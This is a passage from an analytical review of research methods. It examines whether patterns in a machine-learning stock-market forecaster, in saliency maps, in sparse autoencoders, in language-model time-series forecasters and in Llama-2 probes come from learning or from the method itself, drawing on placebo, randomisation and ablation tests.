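Nagel built a simple strategy with the properties he had derived. It averages the last 12 returns with weights that fall linearly, from 12/78 for the latest to 1/78 for the oldest, and divides the result by the average variance of the 15 predictors over the same 12 months. He then ran a spanning regression to see what the complex strategy earned beyond the market and this volatility-timed momentum strategy.

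In the second test, he added an artificial series to the real market returns so that the combined returns tended to reverse over the next two months, then refitted the model every month as before. In the third, he kept the real returns and replaced the predictors with wild-bootstrap versions, which preserved each predictor's persistence and the size of its monthly surprises but randomized the signs of those surprises.

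The table gives the complex strategy's results. The information ratio is the average return that the controls don't explain, divided by the volatility of that part of the return.

| Data | Controls | t-statistic | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Market | 2.42 | 0.255 |
| Real | Market and kernel strategy | −0.12 | −0.013 |
| Real | Market and volatility-timed momentum | 0.95 | 0.100 |
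| Returns with reversals | Market | −1.84 | −0.193 |
| Wild-bootstrap predictors | Market | 2.16 | 0.228 |

The kernel strategy, which uses the similarity formula directly, spans the complex strategy almost exactly, confirming the algebra. Controlling for the simple strategy removes about two thirds of the complex strategy's excess return, and the rest is statistically insignificant. On its own, the simple strategy did better than the complex one, with a t-statistic of 3.68. It also reduced its position ahead of recessions. Nagel attributes this to the predictors' volatility, which tends to be low in good times, making the weights large, and rises as a recession approaches.

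The test with reversals is hard to interpret. By my calculation from Nagel's settings, the artificial series has a correlation of −0.15 with its value one month earlier and −0.19 with its value two months earlier. An estimate from 12 observations has a standard error of about 0.29, so no method could reliably detect these reversals in a single window, and the model's failure to find them is unsurprising. But a model with no built-in preference would have traded in random directions and earned roughly nothing, whereas this one lost money. The loss alone could be chance, since its t-statistic of −1.84 is just short of the usual 5% threshold. The simple momentum strategy lost more clearly, with a t-statistic of −4.10, and the complex model kept giving positive weights to recent returns.

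Nagel's third test is the most informative about the predictors. Random signs destroy any straight-line relationship between the predictors' surprises and later returns, and any that depends on the product of two different predictors' surprises. They also scramble the lagged market return, so the model could no longer get momentum from that input. Even so, the information ratio fell only from 0.255 to 0.228. The wild bootstrap preserves how much each predictor moved, and Nagel accepts that a nonlinear model could in principle use this to predict returns.

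### Kelly and Malamud's reply

Kelly and Malamud (2025) replied in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the challenges had little bearing on the theory or the empirical findings. 양 (2025) sets out their answers to each critic in *Virtue of Complexity*, slides from a seminar on the debate.

They call Nagel's simple strategy a *distillation* of the complex model. In machine learning, distillation means training a small model to imitate a large one, and a successful imitation does not show that the large model learned nothing. Nagel also designed his strategy after the complex model's results were known. Investors had no such formula beforehand. They did have time-series momentum, the average of the last 12 returns divided by their standard deviation, but Kelly and colleagues had compared their model with it and found that it did not explain their results.

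This answers the spanning test well. A formula found with hindsight can describe a model without replacing it, and an investor could reasonably credit the complex model with finding the strategy first. It responds less well to the claim about where the momentum came from. A distilled model imitates behaviour that the large model acquired in training, but the momentum here follows from the regression formula and persisted when Nagel changed the returns.

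Kelly and Malamud also object to changing the returns while keeping the predictors. If the real predictors contain information about real returns, artificial returns weaken that link, so the model's failure to find it is weak evidence against the model. A weaker link would explain a profit that fell to zero, but it would not explain a loss.

Their argument about small samples is more substantial. Each 12-month regression is mostly noise, but the strategy makes more than 1,000 monthly trades, and a slight tilt in the right direction can add up. To see how, split each return into an expected part m, which depends on the predictors, and noise ε that is unrelated to them. The expected profit from one trade is then

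Σ E[wᵢ·mᵢ·m_next] + Σ E[wᵢ·εᵢ·ε_next]

where i runs over the 12 training months and "next" is the month being forecast. The first sum is positive if months with similar predictors have similar expected returns. That can be true even with 12 observations, and it doesn't require accurate forecasts. In the theory of Kelly and colleagues, the second sum is zero because they assume that the noise in different months is independent.

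Nagel's test with reversals made the second sum negative, and total profit became negative too. Momentum in the real noise would make the second sum positive, producing a profit that does not come from the predictors' information. The test shows that the second sum can outweigh the first, but it does not measure either one in the real data. If expected returns change slowly, the first sum also looks like momentum, because recent returns then help predict the next one. Kelly and Malamud's account is therefore compatible with a strategy that trades momentum, so it is hard to refute by finding momentum in the forecasts.

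Low forecast accuracy doesn't settle the dispute either. Most models in the original study had a negative R², which Kelly and colleagues consider compatible with profitable trading. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025) add in *Limits To (Machine) Learning* that a model fitted to limited data necessarily understates how predictable returns are, and they estimate that the gap is large for financial data. Returns may therefore be more predictable than the models' accuracy suggests, but this doesn't show that the market-timing model found any of that predictability.

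There are also theoretical reasons to doubt how much a model can learn from 12 months of data. Fallahgoul derived that any method would need more than 25 to 30 years of data to learn reliably from 12,000 features when they explain 2 to 3% of the variance in returns. This kind of limit applies to the hardest relationships a method might face, and an easier one could need less data. Kelly and Malamud likewise distinguish *nominal complexity*, the number of features per observation, from *effective complexity*. In their account, as Kilic (2026) explains in *Virtue or Mirage?*, performance depends on the strength of the signal and how it is arranged among the predictors. A signal confined to a few main directions of variation would be much easier to learn than the number 12,000 suggests.

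### Two placebo tests

Kelly and Malamud's main evidence against a mechanical explanation was their own placebo test. They generated artificial predictors with the same persistence and covariances as the real ones, but no relation to returns. If persistence alone produced the profits, the model should have done as well with these predictors, but its predictive power disappeared.

Nagel answered that this placebo also removed the changes in volatility that his explanation depends on. Kelly and Malamud drew the predictors' monthly surprises from a normal distribution with constant variance. Real predictors have calm and turbulent periods, and the model takes larger positions in the calm ones. With the placebo predictors, it could no longer take those larger positions at the right times. Nagel's own wild bootstrap kept the original sequence of calm and turbulent months, and most of the performance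 remained.

| Property of the real predictors | Kelly and Malamud's placebo | Nagel's wild bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Kept | Kept |
| Changing volatility | Removed | Kept |
| Direction of each surprise | Removed | Removed |
| Performance | Disappeared | Nearly unchanged |

Kelly and Malamud found that persistence alone does not produce the profits. The profits hardly depend on the direction in which the predictors moved, which is difficult to reconcile with a model that learned what, say, a high dividend-price ratio implies for returns. The predictors' changing volatility appears to be essential.

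Neither test can show why volatility matters. Turbulence in the predictors may help predict future returns, in which case Kelly and Malamud could say that the model exploits a real signal. Nagel could reply, without contradicting them, that the similarity formula would shrink the model's position in turbulent months even if doing so lost money.

### A missing intercept

A year after Nagel's paper, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, traced the results to an even simpler rule. Kelly and colleagues had left the intercept, or constant term, out of their regression. If a regression has an intercept and its features predict nothing, it would ideally set every slope to zero and forecast the average return in its training window. When that window is 12 months, this "historical average" is a basic momentum forecast, so it differs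 from the long-run average that researchers usually use as a baseline.

Even without an intercept, the regression can still forecast the average return in its window. If the features stayed constant for a year, the solution with the smallest coefficients would forecast the mean of that year's 12 returns. Real predictors change little in a year, so their features can partly act as an intercept. Guo and colleagues tested this by subtracting each feature's average within the window, which prevents the features from doing so.

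The table compares versions of the ridgeless model with 12,000 features from 1931 to 2020. The last column adds a strategy based on the 12-month average as a control.

| Version | Sharpe ratio | Correlation with 12-month average strategy | t, market as control | t, market and average as controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With intercept | 0.45 | 0.86 | 3.18 | 1.46 |
| No intercept, as in the original | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.96 | 1.88 |
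| No intercept, features centred | 0.18 | 0.07 | 1.67 | 1.45 |

The 12-month average strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 and a t-statistic of 2.70, compared with a Sharpe ratio of 0.51 for holding the market. Centring the features cut the original model's Sharpe ratio by more than half, so much of its performance depended on their average level. But the original version had a correlation of only 0.38 with the 12-month average, and its t-statistic after controlling for that average was 1.88, just short of significance at the 5% level. The average therefore explains the version with an intercept well but the original less well. Controlling instead for Nagel's strategy, which also adjusts for volatility, left a t-statistic of 0.95, although the two studies processed returns slightly differently.

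Guo and colleagues see an advantage in their benchmark because researchers used historical averages long before this model existed. The benchmark therefore avoids the objection that Nagel designed his strategy with hindsight.

Kelly and Malamud give two reasons for leaving out the intercept. First, they say the average monthly return is close to zero, at 0.007, so the omission should matter little. Guo and colleagues respond that the regression uses returns divided by their recent volatility, which average 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5. Second, Kelly and Malamud argue that an intercept would steer the model toward ordinary momentum. They observe that versions with an intercept correlate strongly with a momentum strategy, which is consistent with the 0.86 correlation in the table. Both sides therefore accept that the version with an intercept mostly trades momentum, but they disagree about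 how much the original does too.

Guo and colleagues also ran a block randomisation. For every forecast, they kept the real returns and replaced the features with a block from a randomly chosen period, which preserved the features' persistence but matched them to the wrong dates. They repeated this 100 times. Features from randomly chosen periods worked about as well as the real ones. The real features gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.43, at the 33rd percentile of the randomised results, and 90% of those results were between 0.42 and 0.44.

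This is strong evidence that the predictors add nothing to the version tested, but that version had an intercept and used cross-validation to set its penalty on large coefficients. In nearly half of all months, the penalty was set to the largest value available, which made the forecast essentially the 12-month average, so the features could do little to improve or worsen it. Running the same randomisation on the original model would be more relevant to the dispute with Kelly and Malamud, because it would keep the predictors' calm and turbulent periods but move them to the wrong dates.

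The theory in the same paper also weakens one argument for complexity. When features are uncorrelated, have equal variance and predict nothing, the ridgeless model's squared error exceeds the unavoidable noise σ² by

σ²/(P/T − 1)

for P features and T observations, as long as P is larger than T. With 12 observations, the excess is σ² for 24 features and only σ²/999 for 12,000. The error falls as features are added even though there is nothing to learn, because the forecasts become smaller. A falling error is therefore not evidence of a signal. It would not explain rising profits, however, and these were the main claim of Kelly and colleagues.

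How researchers combine random draws also affects the comparison between small and large models. Kelly and colleagues repeated the procedure with many sets of random features and averaged the performance figures. Daniel Buncic, another critic, averaged the forecasts before measuring performance and added an intercept, and the advantage of large models disappeared. Kelly and Malamud reply that an average of many small models is itself a complex model. The choice matters little with 12,000 features, where Nagel found that the weights barely varied from one draw to the next.

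### Currencies

Kelly lists several other markets, including bonds, commodities and currencies, in which the Sharpe ratio also rises with the number of features. This is not necessarily independent confirmation, because Moskowitz and colleagues found time-series momentum across many such markets too. A method that imposes momentum would tend to make money in many of them without learning anything from them.

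Kilic, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, tested the approach on eight currencies against the dollar. He used 12,000 features and training windows of 12, 60 and 120 months. His two sets of predictors came from monetary theories of exchange rates and from the Taylor rule, a formula that relates interest rates to inflation and economic output.

At the shortest window, the complex model had up to 97% less squared error than ordinary regression, but this is more because ordinary regression does badly with 12 observations than because the complex model does well. Against the no-change forecast, the complex model was significantly better for only three currencies with Taylor-rule predictors and one with monetary predictors. The average R² across currencies was negative whatever penalty Kilic used.

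A currency trading strategy based on Taylor-rule predictors reached a Sharpe ratio of nearly 0.40 with 120-month windows. When Kilic added an intercept, the profits were no longer statistically significant. He concluded that the original version had mostly picked up each currency's average drift, just as the stock market model could pick up the average return. With 12-month windows, the intercept made almost no difference, which he considers consistent with volatility timing, but those profits were not significant even without it.

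The study shows that the same method can profit from different simple patterns at different window lengths, so a researcher who found that an intercept made no difference at 12 months could not assume the same at 120. The study can't show what happened in the stock market, where the predictors are different and the signal may be stronger.

### The estimator, the predictors and the returns

The estimator made each forecast a weighted sum of the last 12 returns. The predictors' persistence gave recent returns larger positive weights, and their changing volatility set the overall size of the position. This would happen even if the returns had no momentum. The pattern is therefore method-imposed, although it appears only with predictors of this kind. If the predictors' values were random and unrelated from month to month, recent months would not reliably be more similar to the present than older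 ones, and the weights would not favour recent returns.

The returns determined whether the pattern made money. In Nagel's comparison, the complex model and the simple strategies all made nearly all of their gains before the 1970s. Guo and colleagues found a similar decline for the 12-month average, whose t-statistic fell from 3.00 in 1931–1974 to 0.93 in 1975–2020. The rule stayed the same while its profits faded, as one would expect if the profits depended on a feature of the market that had weakened.

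Because the model starts again every month, it computes momentum from the same returns it trains on. This means the retraining tests described earlier can mislead. Giving the 12 training returns random signs would wipe out the profits but barely change the weights. The model would be applying the same rule to meaningless numbers, so the lost profits would not prove that it had learned from real returns. The weights are therefore a better statistic than profits for determining where the momentum came from.

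A model that learns a stable relationship should improve with more data, but this one performed better with a 12-month training window than with longer ones. Kelly and Malamud could answer that older data are misleading because relationships in financial markets change. Nagel also found that the model still traded volatility-timed momentum with windows of 60 and 120 months.

Nagel's claim that the weights arise mechanically is the best-supported part of his case, since it follows from the formula and his tests agree with it. In the spanning regression, about a third of the complex strategy's excess return remains after controlling for volatility-timed momentum. This remainder is statistically insignificant, but that does not show it is zero. It is also unclear what role predictor volatility plays, and whether Nagel's description or the plain 12-month average fits the strategy better. Kelly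 and Malamud still regard extracting a weak signal from many short windows as learning.

The theory behind the virtue of complexity is largely separate from these questions. Nagel accepts that models with many predictors can outperform small ones if properly regularised, and he is more favourable to a related model that uses the characteristics of individual stocks. With 12 months of data, that model probably also leans toward momentum, because the closest match to a stock's current characteristics is usually the same stock a month earlier. But its Sharpe ratio was substantially higher with 360 months, which Nagel takes as a sign that it captures real patterns in returns.

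## Untrained networks and removed components

Nagel could trace the market-timing model's momentum to a formula. This is rarely possible with deep networks, so researchers change the network and check whether the pattern remains. In a *random-weights control*, they repeat the analysis on a network whose weights are random numbers. Training data can affect a network only through its weights, so any pattern that remains must come from the architecture, the test inputs or the measurement. The other approach is ablation, in which researchers remove components of the network.

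### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* marks the pixels that mattered most for an image classifier's answer. A map that traces the bird in a photograph is evidence that the network recognised the bird by its shape only if the map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps do.

In their parameter randomisation test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. They used Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and small networks for images of digits and clothing. In their label randomisation test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained small networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They compared these networks' maps with those from networks trained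 on the true labels.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | After randomising weights | After randomising labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | By how much the output changes when the pixel changes | Map changes | Map changes |
| GradCAM | By the gradient at the last convolutional layer, which covers whole regions | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Gradient times input | By the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Outline stays, signs change | Outline stays, signs change |
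| Guided backpropagation | By the gradient, dropping negative values at each layer | Map stays the same | Map changes but still covers most of the digit |

The two tests rule out different explanations. Random weights remove all the effects of training, including any pattern the fitting procedure imposes. With random coefficients, for example, the market-timing model would no longer favour recent returns, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it had learned to favour them from the data. Label randomisation keeps the fitting procedure and removes only the link between images and labels, much like refitting a forecaster on shuffled returns.

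When a method multiplies the gradient by the input, the outline survives because the background of a digit image consists of zeros, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is. The outline therefore comes from the test image. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps from the randomised Inception network still correlated with the originals when they ignored the signs of the scores. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers, although a person looking at the maps could still make out the bird.

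The architecture can also produce outlines. For example, a network might slide one 3-by-3 filter over an image, set negative results to zero and add up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is then the sum of the weights applied to that pixel wherever the filter's result was positive. In a uniform area, the results are either all positive or all zero, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, some are positive and others are not, so the gradient changes. Even with a random filter, a map of these gradients therefore resembles the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no training.

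*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this conclusion, reporting that the result of the parameter test depends on the images. Its experiments used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Maps from the trained networks highlighted the relevant object, while maps from other networks highlighted both. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test. In an ordinary photograph with one central object, a trained network and a random one may both highlight that object because there is little else to highlight. An unchanged map therefore doesn't prove that a method ignores the weights, but that particular map is still no evidence of what the network learned.

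### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers now use a similar control on language models. At each layer, a transformer represents every token as a vector of numbers, called activations. A single number in this vector often responds to several unrelated concepts. One explanation, the *superposition hypothesis*, is that each vector x is the sum of a few directions from a much larger set, with each direction standing for one concept. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to find these directions. Its encoder computes a strength z for each of many thousands of candidate features, called *latents*, and sets all but a few of them to zero. Its decoder stores a direction d for each latent and rebuilds the vector as

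x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the rebuilt vector close to the original. Researchers then look at the text that activates a latent and try to name the concept.

There are too many latents to describe by hand, so a language model usually writes the descriptions. Researchers score a description by testing how well a language model can use it to distinguish text that activates the latent from text that doesn't. They often treat high scores as evidence that the autoencoder has found concepts the transformer learned.

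Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text, allowing 32 active latents per token, and scored 100 latents from each. They did this for the trained transformers and three random versions. The first had the weights from before training. The second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones in each weight matrix. The third was the same as the second but kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens at the input.

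They also included a negative control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random transformers overlapped and were far above those for the negative control, which were close to chance. The scores seem to depend mainly on each word having a consistent representation, which a random network can provide.

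The scores don't always overlap. Random versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained one, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which the scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. On standard measures of autoencoder quality, random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than the weights from before training did. A difference between a trained network and an untrained one may therefore partly reflect the size of the weights.

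Heap and colleagues offer two accounts of how a random network can produce such results. In the first, the sparsity is already in the text, since any given word is absent from most sentences, and random layers preserve it. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz + noise, where z holds a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. A layer with weight matrix W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

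The same features are active with the same strengths, and only their directions have changed. Researchers can therefore use an autoencoder to look for them in the output much as in the input.

The second account is that random layers create sparsity themselves. Heap and colleagues passed artificial sparse data and plain Gaussian noise through a small random network with one nonlinear step. Autoencoders needed far fewer active latents to represent the original sparse data than the original noise. The difference was small for the network's outputs, because the noise had also become easier to represent sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open which account explains more of the results in transformers.

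The latents of the trained and random transformers differed more than their scores did. In the random transformers, typical latents responded to a single word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "tasks". One latent in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to words about economic development. Heap and colleagues found that latents' activity spread more widely across different tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not of the random ones. Some latents in the trained model also responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

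A latent for "papers" in a random transformer reflects a real pattern in the text, which the model passes through without having learned it. The same latent in a trained transformer could also be pass-through, and a good description of the latent can't show whether it is. The result doesn't show that trained transformers lack learned concepts, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that it does. Static word embeddings can serve as a related control for probes, because they contain information about words but don't process context.

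### Partly random autoencoders

An autoencoder can also score well without learning much itself. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the transformer trained and made part of the autoencoder random. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder's weights. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, training could move each decoder direction only slightly, keeping its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

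In their headline comparison, these baselines score 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The table gives other results for one type of autoencoder, with 73,728 latents, on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept, such as positive sentiment. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

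| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every measure. Among the baselines, the soft-frozen version does best on reconstruction and editing, and the random decoder on probing. The gaps in probing accuracy are also larger than they look, because guessing gives 0.5. The trained autoencoder scores 0.221 above that level and the soft-frozen one 0.159, which is 72% as much. Across two models, three layers and two types of autoencoder, the fully trained version was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 on explained variance.

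Editing scores need a similar adjustment. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.512 and the baselines scored 0.491 to 0.509. These scores are close, but both the trained autoencoder and the baselines barely edit anything.

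The interpretability result mainly concerns the decoder. The score depends on which text activates a latent. The encoder determines that, and training could still change the encoder in the soft-frozen version. When Korznikov and colleagues made the encoder random instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, so activation patterns that training can't shape are evidently much harder to describe.

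The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. Training can choose u freely, so d can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of this model typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within 0.8 of any of the random starting directions. That rules out a close match, but it leaves room for a substantial learned part. When they raised the limit to 0.95, probing accuracy fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, so most of the performance survived even then.

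Their artificial data provide more direct evidence that good reconstruction can mislead. They created vectors from 3,200 known features, each a direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK found 3), while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the rest 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones. But these features were independent of one another, unlike those in a language model.

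Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a rejection of the method. That seems right, because a latent can correspond to something the transformer learned even if a random baseline gets the same score. But a high score alone does not show that it does. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance, so a useful latent has to beat the best of many random ones.

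### Removing the language model from a forecaster

Forecasting researchers remove components more often than they randomise them. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was an early challenge to complicated forecasters. Its model, DLinear, splits a series into a trend and a seasonal part and applies a linear layer to each. Tan, Merrill and colleagues recount in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) that DLinear outperformed the leading transformer forecasters of the time, including Informer, Autoformer and FEDformer. Like Zeng and colleagues, they expect a model that represents order well to forecast much worse when its inputs are shuffled.

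Tan and colleagues studied three forecasters built around language models: OneFitsAll and CALF, which use GPT-2, and Time-LLM, which uses LLaMA. In each, some layers convert a numerical series into vectors, the language model processes the vectors, and a final layer produces the forecast. The researchers removed the language model, or replaced it with a single attention layer or a single transformer block, and retrained the rest. They compared each forecaster with its simplified versions on 13 datasets using two error measures, for 26 comparisons per forecaster. At least one simplified version beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19.

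These counts overstate the benefit of removing the language model because each original had to beat three replacements. If all four versions were equally good and chance decided the winner, a replacement would win 19.5 of 26 comparisons on average. The result for OneFitsAll is therefore what we would expect if the language model made no difference. Simply removing the language model from Time-LLM lowered the mean absolute error on 8 of 13 datasets and raised it on 5. The case against the language model is stronger when we include size and training time. On weather data, Time-LLM had about 6.6 billion parameters and took 3,003 minutes to train, while the simplified versions had about 0.25 million and took just over 2 minutes.

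Another test kept GPT-2's architecture in CALF but replaced its pretrained weights with random ones. After training on the time series, the randomly initialized model did best in 8 of 16 comparisons and the pretrained model in 3. The pretrained model without further training did best in the other 5. GPT-2's pretraining on text was of little use here.

The shuffling test gave less clear results. On hourly readings from an electrical transformer, shuffling the whole input raised Time-LLM's error by 51.8% with the language model and 56.0% without it. Both versions used the order of the data, and that ability did not come from the language model. But on weekly illness data, the error rose by 99.0% with the language model and 76.5% without it. Tan and colleagues conclude that the original forecasters were no more vulnerable to shuffling than the simplified ones, which fits the first dataset better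 than the second.

### The case for keeping the language model

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* that these tests were too small. They trained forecasters containing the full GPT-2 jointly on 55 datasets, then tested them on 10 of these and on 7 others not used in training. GPT-2's weights were fixed in one design and trainable in the other. For each design, they compared the pretrained GPT-2 with a randomly initialised copy and with no language model.

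| Comparison | Fixed weights: familiar datasets | Fixed weights: new datasets | Trainable weights: familiar datasets | Trainable weights: new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained version best of all three | 6 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 7 |
| Pretrained better than random | 10 of 10 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 7 |
| Random better than removal | 0 of 10 | 0 of 7 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 7 |

The table shows that the apparent benefit of pretraining depends on the control. With fixed weights, the pretrained model beat the random one on all 17 datasets. But the fixed random network did worse than no network at all, because it scrambles the data and the surrounding layers have to undo this. Compared with removing the network, the pretrained model did better on 6 of the 10 familiar datasets and worse on the other 4. With trainable weights, even a random GPT-2 usually beat removal, which suggests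 that its additional capacity was useful without any knowledge from text.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the earlier negative results do not hold at scale. Their evidence is strongest for new datasets, which most earlier tests left out. It does not overturn the finding that a language model adds little when a forecaster trains and tests on one small dataset. Win counts also don't show how large the improvements are. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed.

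### Testing components in many combinations

One ablation tests a component in a single setting, and the result could reverse in another. In *CombinationTS*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore divided forecasters into five interchangeable parts. An input transformation prepares the series, an embedding turns it into vectors, an encoder processes them, a decoder produces the forecast, and an output transformation restores the original scale. They tested each choice of embedding and encoder under the same 600 conditions, which varied in dataset, forecast horizon, input length, network size and learning rate.

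In their main comparison, they replaced the encoder with an "identity" that passes its input on unchanged. The table gives the mean squared error for forecasts 96 steps ahead on electrical transformer readings (ETTh1, 7 series) and on electricity use by 321 customers.

| Encoder | ETTh1, average | ETTh1, best setting | Electricity, average | Electricity, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.391 | 0.364 | 0.168 | 0.142 |
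| Simple neural network (MLP) | 0.437 | 0.370 | 0.160 | 0.134 |
| Transformer | 0.452 | 0.372 | 0.154 | 0.132 |

On ETTh1, the identity beat the transformer by 0.061 on average but by only 0.008 when each had its best setting. Much of the transformer's disadvantage came from settings that suited it poorly, so its average depends on which settings the researchers included. The smaller gap matters more to a user who tunes a model carefully. On the electricity data, the transformer was better on both measures, so Wang and colleagues overstate their case when they call deep encoders "over-parameterized noise generators" on standard benchmarks. The transformer may have done better on the electricity data because that dataset has many more series for attention to learn from, but their experiment does not isolate that cause.

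The forecaster could still learn when the identity replaced its encoder, because the decoder, and in most versions the embedding, had trainable weights. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the accuracy to the embedding, especially to whether it represents a series as single time steps, as short segments or as one whole vector. If such a forecaster reproduced a daily rhythm, the rhythm could have come from the training data even without a deep encoder.

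### Why an ablation can mislead

When two components compute the same thing, removing one can make it look unimportant, just as with overlapping inputs. If two components compute last week's return and the next layer takes the larger output, removing either one changes nothing because the other supplies the same number. Only removing both reveals that the forecaster uses last week's return.

Retraining makes such compensation more likely, since the remaining parts can learn to take over the missing component's function. The ablations by Tan and colleagues therefore show that a forecaster can work without a language model, but not that the language model in the original forecaster contributed nothing. Retraining can also introduce other differences. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that anyone who removes the language model and also changes the normalisation, the preprocessing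 or the amount of tuning is evaluating a different system.

Removing a component while leaving the rest of the network unchanged creates another problem, because the later layers receive activations unlike any in training. Suppose a component outputs h = 5 + 0.1s, where s is a useful signal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the next layer subtracts 5. If the original forecast was the best possible one, removing the signal should raise the squared error by 0.1² = 0.01. But if the researcher sets h to zero, the next layer still subtracts 5 and the error rises by 25.01, which makes the component look about 2,500 times as important as it is. Setting h to its average of 5 gives the correct increase of 0.01. Using the average doesn't always solve the problem, since a component's average output may never occur together with the other components' current outputs.

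Even a perfectly measured drop doesn't show where a pattern came from. One of the input transformations that Wang and colleagues tested stores a learned repeating cycle, such as the rise and fall of electricity use over a day. It lowered the average error on the electricity data from 0.206 to 0.200 but raised it on weather data. If this stored cycle were a forecaster's only way to represent a daily rhythm, removing it would eliminate the rhythm from the forecasts. Training on data with no daily rhythm would do the same, because the cycle's shape is learned from the data.

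If removing either the component or the regularity in the data eliminates the rhythm, the rhythm can't be divided into a share from each. Each removal would account for 100% of it, for a total of 200%.

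## Decoding places, dates and emotions from language models

It is just as hard to tell where a pattern comes from when researchers look inside a language model. They often train a *probe*, a small model that predicts a property, such as a city's latitude, from the network's internal activations. A probe's accuracy is also an output statistic, and a high score can have several sources, although researchers usually conclude from one that the network represents the property. The network may have learned something like a map, or the words in a place's name may already indicate where it is. The probe may also have learned much of the relationship between names and locations during its own training, which would make the pattern a measurement artefact.

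### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They fed the models the names of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures, among other things, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. Each name became a row of several thousand numbers. With these rows in a table A and the true coordinates or dates in a table Y, they chose the weights W that minimise

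‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

This is ridge regression, and its solution is W = (A′A + λI)⁻¹A′Y. The predicted latitude of a place is a weighted sum of the model's activations for that place.

On names that the probes had not seen, R² was 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. Larger models did better, but more flexible probes barely improved the results. Results were weakest for locations within New York City, where the best linear probe reached 0.36. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that their results supported the view that language models learn representations that reflect the real world, rather than only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics".

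They also saw how the probe could mislead them. Suppose the activations contain one direction for "in France", another for "in Chile" and so on. A probe could multiply each signal by the country's average latitude and add up the results. It would place every town at the centre of its country, using latitudes stored in the probe's weights rather than in the model's activations.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark retrained the probes with one country left out at a time. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predictions fell closer to the true location, which would be 0.5 for random guesses. In the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes put missing countries in roughly the right direction from the centre of the map, but not in the right position. They called this weak evidence for a real map, because the activations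 could also contain signals for larger regions that cross borders.

### Control tasks

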